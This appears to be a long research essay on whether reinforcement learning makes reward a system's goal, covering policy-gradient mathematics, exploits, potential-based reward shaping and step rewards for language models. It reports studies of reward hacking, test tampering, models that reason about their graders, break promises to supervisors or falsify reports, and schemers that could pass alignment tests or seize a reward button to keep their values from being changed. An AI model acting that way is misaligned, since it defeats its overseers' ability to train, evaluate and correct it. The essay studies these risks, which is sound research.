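In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot is recognizing, grasping and carrying trash, so training strengthens the computations behind these actions. Suppose the robot later learns that the button triggers the updates. Turner asks why it would seize the button, since its training has never strengthened plans for getting the button pressed. A robot that aims to put trash away even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

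Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner allows that training could produce one. If a system already acts because it expects reward, and then receives it, training strengthens that way of deciding. The strong claim therefore depends on what a system is computing when it succeeds.

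The mathematics behind the weak claim is short. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a policy gives to action a in situation s. Take a single decision first, in which action a earns reward R(a). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) R(a).

1. The rewards do not depend on the system's parameters, so the gradient is ∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a).
2. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity. So ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), which means that ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a).
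3. Substituting gives ∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a).

Each term is now multiplied by the probability of taking that action, so the sum is an average over the actions the system takes. Engineers can estimate this average by letting the system act and recording what happens.

For a sequence of actions, the probability of the whole sequence is a product. It contains the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each result. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the parameters. With G for the return, the total reward of the sequence, the policy gradient is

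∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(a|s) × G],

where the sum runs over the steps of the sequence and E means the average over sequences. The factor ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and G sets how far the parameters move. Reward appears only as a multiplier. The system does not need to receive it as an input or contain any part that predicts it. Nothing in the formula prevents a system from predicting reward either, and if such predictions lead to well-paid actions, the same update can strengthen them.

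The formula also explains why Turner corrected the essay in November 2022. The first version described reward in policy gradient methods as reinforcing the computations that came before it, which is not true in general. The gradient points towards whatever parameter changes would make the action more likely, and these can include changes to parts of the network that did little to produce the action. The corrected version describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

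### An exploit that the system rarely tries

Suppose a system has two options. An exploit pays 1 and honest work pays 0.8. The system takes the exploit with probability p, which depends on a single parameter θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.2p. Since p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient is

p(1 − p) × 0.2.

The exploit always pays 0.2 more, but the push towards it depends on how often the system already takes it. The last column shows roughly how many exact gradient steps, at a learning rate of 1, it takes before the system uses the exploit half the time:

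| Starting probability of the exploit | Push towards it | Steps to reach one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 540 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 5,100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 5 million |

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so the tiny average in the last row comes from very rare exploits that each give a push of about 0.2.

The result is different for a system that still fails at most of its tasks. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety research group Geodesic, adds failure as a third option with zero reward. The push on each option is then its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose the system fails 90 per cent of the time, works honestly 9 per cent for a reward of 0.8, and exploits 1 per cent for a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.082. Honest work gets a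 push of 0.09 × 0.718, or about 0.065, and the exploit gets 0.01 × 0.918, or about 0.009. Honest work therefore gets seven times the push despite its lower reward. As the system improves at honest work, the average rises towards 0.8 and the exploit's advantage shrinks towards 0.2.

In this model, making the exploit rare at the start only delays the system from learning it. Geodesic found that systems starting with the exploit suppressed learned honest work first, then turned sharply towards the exploit if training went on long enough. Training on the exact gradient always reaches the highest-reward option eventually. When training used small samples, chance also affected the outcome. Identical starting points led to different results, and some runs that should have been too short to learn the exploit sampled it early and learned it. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced this variation.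 Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, and they don't establish that language models behave the same way.

Experiments on trained agents suggest that the dependence on early successes can be even sharper. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether agents in an artificial world learn to switch to a new action after their own failures. The researchers trained the agents with GRPO, and the result depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a success with the new action. Agents below a threshold kept to their old behaviour, while those above it found the new action and applied it across different rules. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on luck.

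A designer can estimate the number of such groups before training, but would need experiments on a similar system to find the threshold. The study did not test PPO, and its fitted rule failed to predict results for new model sizes.

### Systems that search for reward

A planner is a system that predicts the results of its options and picks the best. If it ranks options by predicted reward, and its model predicts 1 for the exploit and 0.8 for honest work, it picks the exploit the first time it faces the choice. The factor p(1 − p) does not apply, because the planner can pick the exploit without having tried it before.

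Value iteration, an older method, reaches the same result with a table that estimates how much reward the agent can collect from each state. Each sweep updates every entry to the best available sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or walk five steps and take 10, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. After one sweep, the 10 appears only at the far end of the path. Each later sweep carries it back one step, as 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and finally 5.9. After six sweeps, the starting state's entry has risen from 1 to 5.9, so the agent walks to the larger reward.

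Turner makes the same point with the example of a drug on the other side of the world. If the drug were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send a person there to take it. Turner replies that the guarantee depends on conditions that real systems do not meet, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This reply is good for agents that learn only by trial, but less convincing for a planner with an accurate model, which can find a distant reward without going there.

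Game-playing systems led to disagreement on this question. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, combines a trained network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Critics of the essay argued that enough search corrects the network's errors and converges on the true reward. Programs of this type will give up pieces or territory while ahead if that makes a win more certain, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

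Turner answered that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on learned evaluations. The system might therefore pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning. Turner agreed that reward would be the target if the system chose its moves mainly by searching directly over the reward signal. Board games cannot settle this, because winning and being rewarded are the same event in them.

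The strong claim is harder to defend for the Dreamer systems. They learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and improve a policy on sequences that the model generates. An exploit can become common in these sequences before the system has tried it in the real environment, so rarity gives much less protection.

Turner had already written in 2022 that the strong claim might depend on the choice of algorithm. A September 2023 note at the top of the essay limited that claim to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes PPO and the older method REINFORCE. A model-free system does not learn to predict its environment in order to plan. Turner never limited the weak claim in this way, and holds that it applies to any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. In support, the essay cites the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, since these rewards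 are hard to read as a statement of what designers value.

### Whether selection favours reward-seeking

Most large language models learn through policy gradients, so the narrower claim still covers important systems. The main objection is that a system that understands its own training can work out what will score well and do that. Critics expect this to earn more reward than simply trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time.

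Turner replies that training selects for pursuing whatever accompanies reward as much as for pursuing reward itself. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours seeking reward. Turner also expects a system to acquire some other aim before it understands reward, which would give it a reason to avoid rewiring itself to care about reward.

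The first part of this reply holds only while the reward agrees with the task. Suppose they agree in 95 cases out of 100, and in the other five an exploit gets a reward of 1 while honest work gets 0. A system that always does the task averages 0.95 and an equally skilled reward-seeker averages 1, so training can select on that difference. The second part is not very reassuring even if it is correct, because a system with some other aim could protect that aim by scoring well, as a schemer would. A footnote to the essay quotes a similar point from Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner prompted the essay. Pope expects that the AI would probably try to control the button anyway, to keep others from changing its values.

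Broad training may strengthen the objection. Turner noted in 2022 that solving mazes and writing sonnets might both reinforce reasoning about reward, while the skills specific to each task would be reinforced only in that task's setting. *Physics of RL* (2026) models this mathematically, building on Mallen's account of how training selects motives. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and improvement on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

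A system trained on a single task can come to rely on reasoning about reward, rather than on a skill specific to that task, if the reasoning starts out more effective and the skill doesn't improve too fast. This can also happen if the reasoning starts out less effective but improves quickly enough to become the better of the two. Training on many tasks makes it more likely, provided that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. A system that rarely reasons about reward at first can still come to rely on it, but needs more varied training to do so.

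The model assumes much of what makes this happen. It treats reasoning about reward as a single quantity and assumes that getting better at a task without such reasoning does not improve performance with it. Commenters pointed out that the model leaves out the extra computation this reasoning requires. If a reward-seeker still needs the specific skill for the task, training might improve performance more by strengthening that skill directly. Another commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The model's main contribution is a list of quantities to measure, and its author proposes measuring them in small language models built for the purpose.

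Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people do not generally aim to spread their genes. Turner concludes from this that selecting for something does not, in general, produce a system that optimizes for it. Critics called the analogy weak evidence about AI, because human brains do much more than search for policies that earn reward. The analogy also mixes two processes, since evolution selected genomes over many generations while a brain learns from its own rewards within one lifetime.

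Evidence about that second process is mixed. Most people do not devote their lives to drugs, but some do. Commenters on Turner's later work added that obesity rose as manufacturers made food more rewarding. One counterexample refutes the view that selection always produces an optimizer for whatever it selects for, but it is only weak evidence about how often this happens. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to work on, whereas current language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

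Another objection is that developers may select for reward-seeking even if one particular algorithm does not, because they test many methods and keep those that produce high reward. Turner's reply about correlates applies here too, because a method can produce high scores without producing a system that thinks about scores. But the two-action example relied on the system rarely trying the exploit. Developers work hard to make systems discover higher-reward actions, and methods that succeed will also make systems discover exploits faster.

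### Models that reason about their graders

Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) distinguishes two behaviours that often share a name. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce a highly rewarded output, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Turner regards almost everything observed so far as specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This result fits the strong claim, but it could also mean that Claude tampered too rarely during training for the behaviour to be reinforced.

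In the same post, Turner withdraws an argument from 2022. Turner had reasoned that reward could become the main goal only if a system pursued it early in training, before it could know what reward was, but pretrained language models already know what it is. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard reinforcement learning. The prediction would fail only if a system chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

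Some commenters thought the distinction was too strict. One said that OpenAI's o3 tries to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, which includes tampering with tests. This commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expected the way it pursues tasks to make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons.

OpenAI's o3 reasoned about scoring more often as its training progressed. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased in capability tests.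 In one environment it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase.

Later alignment training had uneven effects. Between the end of the capabilities run and release, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in a test about falsifying logs. In a coding test with an impossible task, it fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that where such reasoning fell, the model may have learned not to write these thoughts down.

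*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly changes what a model believes about its grader, because written reasoning cannot show what the model would have done with different beliefs. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use single quotation marks more than the second.

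The experiment had to include someone whose preference opposed the grader's. In early trials that stated only one preference, models assumed that other people shared it, so a change of style could have been an attempt to please users.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities run, using three features of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts between users, leaders and an invented European law, so they had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

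The researchers then set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep its word or finish the work:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, about falsifying reports, the gap was also small early and large late. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late checkpoint outputs 4.

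Other models gave similar results. Redwood Research had trained two open models to cheat on coding tests. In one measure of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, although the invented documents never mentioned the cheats. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing internal activity away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so some of its reward depended on that representation.

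These results are strong evidence against the idea that training leaves a system with only habits tied to each task, but they do not show that reward is the main goal of any released model. The evidence of a trend comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker in some tests than in others. The method also can't distinguish a system that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The study did not give models a chance to seize the reward signal, which a test of Turner's prediction would require.

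It is also unclear how far such behaviour extends beyond tasks that look like training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A coding assistant may keep exaggerating its success to a user who plainly dislikes the exaggeration, which looks more like a reflex than an attempt to please anyone. In the discussion that followed, a researcher who had measured reward-seeking pointed to the experiments that changed models' beliefs. The essay's author already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but argued that whether they do so depends on the setting. One model could have both patterns, and a test in a single setting would miss one of them.

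### Using the weak claim without relying on the strong one

The weak claim applies broadly. The policy gradient can be derived for any architecture that assigns smoothly varying probabilities to actions. Optimizers such as Adam and Muon reshape the update, but reward still helps determine it. Evolution strategies also use rewards to decide how to change the parameters, and a loss updates a system in a similar way. The claim is only incomplete for a planner that also uses a reward function to choose its actions.

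The strong claim does not generalize well to other systems. Adding a planner can make it false. Even with the same policy gradient algorithm, the claim is less secure for a system that already understands reward, trains on many kinds of task, and receives reward that often departs from the intended goal. A language model trained as an agent may meet all three conditions, none of which held for Turner's robot.

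The weak claim implies that designers should look at what the system does when it earns reward, as well as which outcomes the reward ranks highest. Before training, they can sample the starting model to estimate how often it uses known exploits. During training, they can inspect the first batches closely, since early successes have a lasting influence. Turner advised keeping the reward button away from a system until it can model what pressing the button would do to it.

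In the two-action example, limiting exploration delays the exploit but doesn't prevent it. Reducing the exploit's starting probability from 0.1 to 0.001 makes it take about 75 times as many steps to become common. Halving its advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 only doubles the time, but reducing its reward below 0.8 makes training favor the other action. Limiting early exploration therefore suits short training runs and exploits that nobody has found yet. For a known exploit in a long run, designers should correct the reward.

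The starting model also matters when the reward is correct. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that began as a mixture of two policies, called Alice and Bob, each suited to a differently labelled version of the same questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's version improved accuracy there but reduced it to zero on Alice's, because training had selected the Bob policy, which fails on Alice's version. Designers should therefore test the starting model for unwanted ways of succeeding, and repeat the tests during training, using tasks that earn no reward.

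Turner concluded from the strong claim that designers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and concentrate on building good reasoning inside the system. Building good reasoning is sensible whether or not the prediction holds, but giving up on a safe reward function is risky, because a system that does pursue reward will exploit whatever errors the function contains. It may also pass alignment tests by working out what they reward. Developers can check for this by running the changed-belief test on successive checkpoints. If later checkpoints are more sensitive to the grader, good scores on alignment tests are weaker evidence of how the model will behave when nobody is grading it.

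## Adding rewards without changing the best behaviour

Designers sometimes add to a reward that is already correct. If reward comes only at a distant goal, nothing guides the learner until it first gets there. For example, if a task takes 20 moves and only one of two options is right at each move, random choices will succeed about once in a million attempts. Reward shaping means giving extra rewards along the way. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, compares it to teaching a dog to fetch slippers by first rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers.

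When designers add rewards, the best way to earn them may be to ignore the goal. A theorem from 1999 describes a form of added reward that avoids this problem in any environment and for any kind of learner.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their recollection that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without penalizing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalized on the rest. Parr gives a similar example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for reaching the ball, so it touches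 the ball repeatedly without trying to score.

For example, suppose an agent can move between two states, A and B, and can also step from B to a goal that gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. From A, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and moving back and forth forever is worth 0.

Now suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move from A to B. Going to the goal is then worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Cycling earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, so the best policy is now to cycle forever and never go to the goal.

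A bonus below about 0.84 would have been harmless here. But with γ = 0.99, the limit falls to 0.08, because later bonuses lose less of their value. To choose a safe bonus of this kind, a designer has to know the discount, the value of the goal and the loops the environment allows.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs none of this knowledge except the discount. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

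γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

To prove it, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot affect where it started, so the added rewards change every policy's total by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of policies and the gaps between them, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

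In the example, set Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Moving from A to B now earns 0.9, moving back costs 1, and the step from B to the goal pays 4 − 1 = 3:

| Route | No bonus | Bonus of 1 for A to B | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A to the goal | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| From A, cycling | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| From B to the goal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| From B, cycling | 0 | 4.74 | −1 |

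Compared with no shaping, the potential-based bonus leaves both values from A unchanged and lowers both values from B by 1, which is Φ(B).

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Parr explains that in this case the bonuses around any loop have to add up to zero. If they do, the total bonus between two states is the same by every route, so it can be written as a difference between two potentials. If the bonuses around some loop add up to 1, they will cause a mistake in any environment where the original reward for going round that loop is −0.5. The agent should avoid the loop, but with the bonus it gains 0.5 each time round. A designer who knows the environment contains no such loop can still use other bonuses safely.

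The cancellation depends on using the right discount, which Parr notes people sometimes leave out. Suppose Φ(B) = 10 and the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving to B earns 10, and moving back loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9 at the start. Each cycle therefore gains 1, and cycling returns 5.26, again more than the 4.6 for reaching the goal.

Shaping can still change the best behaviour when episodes end. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) pointed out that after N steps the sum still contains γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent finishes. In one example, an agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10, respectively. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward by choosing the state with no reward of its own. The remedy is to treat the potential as zero wherever an episode stops,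 even if it stops only because time has run out.

### Why the bonus can help at all

The theorem ranks policies, but engineers usually stop training a network before it reaches an optimal one.

The same proof gives a stronger result for policy gradient methods. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same constant, so it does not change the gradient of the return with respect to the parameters. With exact gradients, training would take the same steps with the bonus as without it. If the agent reaches the goal only once in a million attempts, the bonus would not make the average update towards the goal any larger.

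Shaping can still help because engineers estimate gradients from samples. A potential that tracks the eventual return makes these estimates less noisy, while an unrelated one adds noise, as *PhysEDA* (2026) notes in an application to chip design.

Many methods also use learned estimates of future reward, and shaping can change these methods' average update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used method in which a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get in judging an action. At λ = 1, the average update is correct even if the learned estimates are wrong. Lower values make the updates less noisy, but errors in the estimates can then bias them.

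This bias can provide the guidance that designers want. In the example with Φ(B) = 1, suppose λ is 0 and the learned estimates all start at zero. When the agent moves from A to B, it earns 0.9. The method credits the move with the full 0.9 and ignores the penalty of 1 for leaving B on the next step, so the agent can learn to go to B before it has reached the goal. If it only cycles, it gradually learns that B leads to a loss of 1, and the credit for moving there falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The guidance is temporary, but it can last long enough for the agent to find the goal.

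### Shaping as a first guess

In methods that store their estimates in a table, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting from different estimates. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move, it shifts that estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

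Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts.

The example from earlier illustrates this. Let the first learner start with zeros everywhere, and the second with 1 in its entries for B. With a learning rate of 0.5, the updates are:

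| Move | With bonuses | With different starting values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.45 | 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45 |
| B to the goal | 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5 | 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 |

The two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Most rules for choosing actions use only the differences between the actions' values, so under those rules both learners choose each action with the same probability.

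*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under "unrealistically strict conditions", because both learners must have the same sequence of experiences. This objection seems too harsh for learners that use a table. If both choose actions with the same probabilities, any sequence of experiences is as likely for one as for the other, so they will learn equally well on average.

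The equivalence also means that a bad potential can slow learning as much as bad starting values. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Reward shaping can fail to help even with a perfect potential. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a tabular learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square under the best policy as the potential. The learner converged quickly when its value estimates started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 meant it had to try every action before it could recognize the best one. When the estimates started at −1, even poor actions it had already tried looked better than untried ones,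 so it tended to repeat them.

### What happens in a deep network

Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store their values in a table, but part of it extends to neural networks. Suppose one network trains with the bonus, and a second trains without it but has a fixed Φ(s) added to its output to give its estimate. If both start with the same parameters and train on the same experiences, their prediction errors are identical. Φ(s) does not depend on the parameters, so their gradients are identical too. This holds for any architecture and optimizer.

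Training a network to output Φ(s) before reinforcement learning begins is different because it changes the parameters, and therefore how later updates affect other states. Initial estimates are also less stable in a network than in a table. A table entry keeps its starting value until the agent visits that state, but a network uses the same parameters for all states, so its estimate for a state can change before the agent visits it.

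Müller and Kudenko tested how much this matters by adding a constant to the potential of every state except final ones. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged but adds a fixed amount b to the bonus at every step except the last. They trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, on two standard control problems.

In Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, shaping with b at or below zero produced faster learning and better policies than no shaping. With b above zero, performance stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, where the agent rocks a car back and forth to get it out of a valley, only b = 0 and b = 1 reliably produced a policy that solved the task. All these versions are equivalent under the theorem, but the choice of b determined whether training succeeded. The experiments used small problems and only one deep learning algorithm,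 but they refute the idea that equivalent rewards produce equivalent trained systems.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

A language model may write a long solution or run several searches before its answer is scored as correct or incorrect. Developers often try to reward individual steps as well, and some of these rewards have failed in the same way as the bicycle reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They combined a reward for correct answers with scores from a second model that judged each step. The first model learned to pad its solutions with meaningless steps, some only a single word or emoji, because almost every step earned a positive score. It became less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

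One of their remedies was to reward differences between the scores of adjacent steps, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the model adds. Another was to cap each step's score. Both made training more stable for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Other ways of rewarding steps can cause the opposite problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a method that compared each response's step scores with the average for other responses. This penalized responses with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as one extremely long step.

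Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, designed a potential for models that answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. After each search, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of producing a correct answer from the text so far. The potential is the logarithm of this probability, and each turn earns the change in potential, multiplied by a constant. Suppose the constant is 1 and the final potential is zero, as in their proof. The table compares two useful searches with two useless ones:

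| | Useful searches | Useless searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before searching | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the first search | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the second search | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Bonus for the first search | 2.3 | 0 |
| Bonus for the second search | 1.6 | 0 |
| Bonus for the final turn | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Total bonus | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The total is the same in both cases, so only the final answers determine how whole policies rank. But the useful searches bring their bonus earlier, which helps the learner identify them.

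With these bonuses, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7 per cent exactly correct answers across seven sets of questions, compared with 37.3 per cent with PPO and a reward for the final answer alone. Most of the gain came from questions that require several facts. On one such set, accuracy rose from 8.9 to 17.1 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less, from 30.2 to 33.6 per cent. Rewarding turns is not enough on its own, since a PPO version that rewarded the larger model for using the search tool correctly averaged only 29.5 per cent.

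Xie and colleagues used λ = 1 and no discount, settings under which a potential-based bonus does not change the average policy gradient. The improvement therefore probably comes mainly from less noisy updates, although PPO's limits on the size of each update could also contribute.

*IG-Search* (2026) reports a similar gain for a 3-billion-parameter model, 1.6 percentage points over the best method that scored only whole attempts. It rewards each search for how much information it adds, and applies this reward to the words of that search query. The reward still provides a training signal when every sampled answer is wrong. A strictly potential-based bonus could not do this on average if the model never succeeded, because the bonuses for whole attempts would cancel. The rewards in *IG-Search* do not have to cancel, so they can guide the model, but the theorem therefore does not rule out a preference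 for informative searches over correct answers.

Papers on related methods also report faster learning. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2026) combines a reward for each turn with a reward for the outcome, and reports higher accuracy and better use of data. *TRACE* (2026) rewards each tool call based on how much it changes the predictability of the answer, and finds that performance improves earlier in training.

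Small changes to the formula can remove the guarantee. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards a model when its belief in the right answer rises, but does not penalize it when the belief falls. If the belief rose from 0.2 to 0.6, fell back to 0.2 and rose to 0.6 again, the model would be rewarded twice for the same rise, as in the bicycle example. This may be hard to exploit in practice, because evidence from earlier turns stays in the model's context.

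*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents its bonus as potential-based, but the bonus adds up to the score of the finished response, which is the leftover term that Grześ identified. Two correct answers that would otherwise tie can therefore receive different total rewards. Designers may want to favour the better-reasoned answer, but doing so changes the objective.

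Sources also disagree about potentials that change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the usual guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that it still holds. Each is right in some cases, because the added rewards cancel only if the amount the agent gains on entering a state matches the amount it loses on leaving. For example, they don't cancel if Φ(B) is 1 when the agent arrives at B and 0.5 when it leaves. A designer can ensure that the amounts match by changing the potential only between episodes, as Xie and colleagues do when they refresh their frozen model.

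### A guarantee about rewards

The theorem carries over to new systems better than any of the earlier claims. It is a fact about sums of rewards, so it holds for a table, a transformer or a planner, and for any optimizer. It also gives designers an exact formula that, unlike the limit on the learning rate, does not have to be recalculated for each dataset.

For example, a designer might want to reward a coding agent for making more tests pass. A bonus for each newly passing test would let the agent earn reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. If the potential is the number of passing tests, breaking a test subtracts as much reward as repairing it adds, apart from the discount that the formula already accounts for. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows the potential to depend on an agent's whole history, so designers can also use measures such as how many files it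 has read.

Rewarding each milestone only once is less safe. It stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which course of action yields the most reward. An agent might take a long detour to reach a milestone that the task does not require.

Designers can check their implementation by adding up the discounted bonuses in each recorded episode. The total should be the same for all episodes that begin in the same state. If longer episodes have higher totals, the agent can probably earn more by delaying the end.

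This guarantee is limited for a trained system. If training finds a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward, that policy is also optimal for the original reward. If training stops earlier, the policy falls short of optimal by the same amount under both rewards, but it may differ from the one that training without the bonus would have produced. When several policies tie for the best score, shaping leaves them tied but can affect which one the network learns. This matters for alignment because a schemer and a system with the intended goal could earn the same reward throughout training.

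The formula also preserves any errors in the original reward. If editing the test file was the best policy before shaping, it is still the best policy afterwards. If reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, bonuses for progress could also teach a system to pursue signs of progress, even though no optimal policy would sacrifice the goal for them. Designers should therefore judge a shaped system by its score on the original task, and compare its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks with that of a system trained without the bonus.

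## Predicting motives from what training selects

Two motives that lead to the same behaviour earn the same reward, yet researchers hold firm, conflicting views about which motives reinforcement learning produces. Some expect powerful systems to pursue reward, others expect schemers with almost any long-term goal, and others a collection of habits tied to particular situations. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris pointed out that these predictions share the justification that a system with any of these motives would behave in ways that training rewards.

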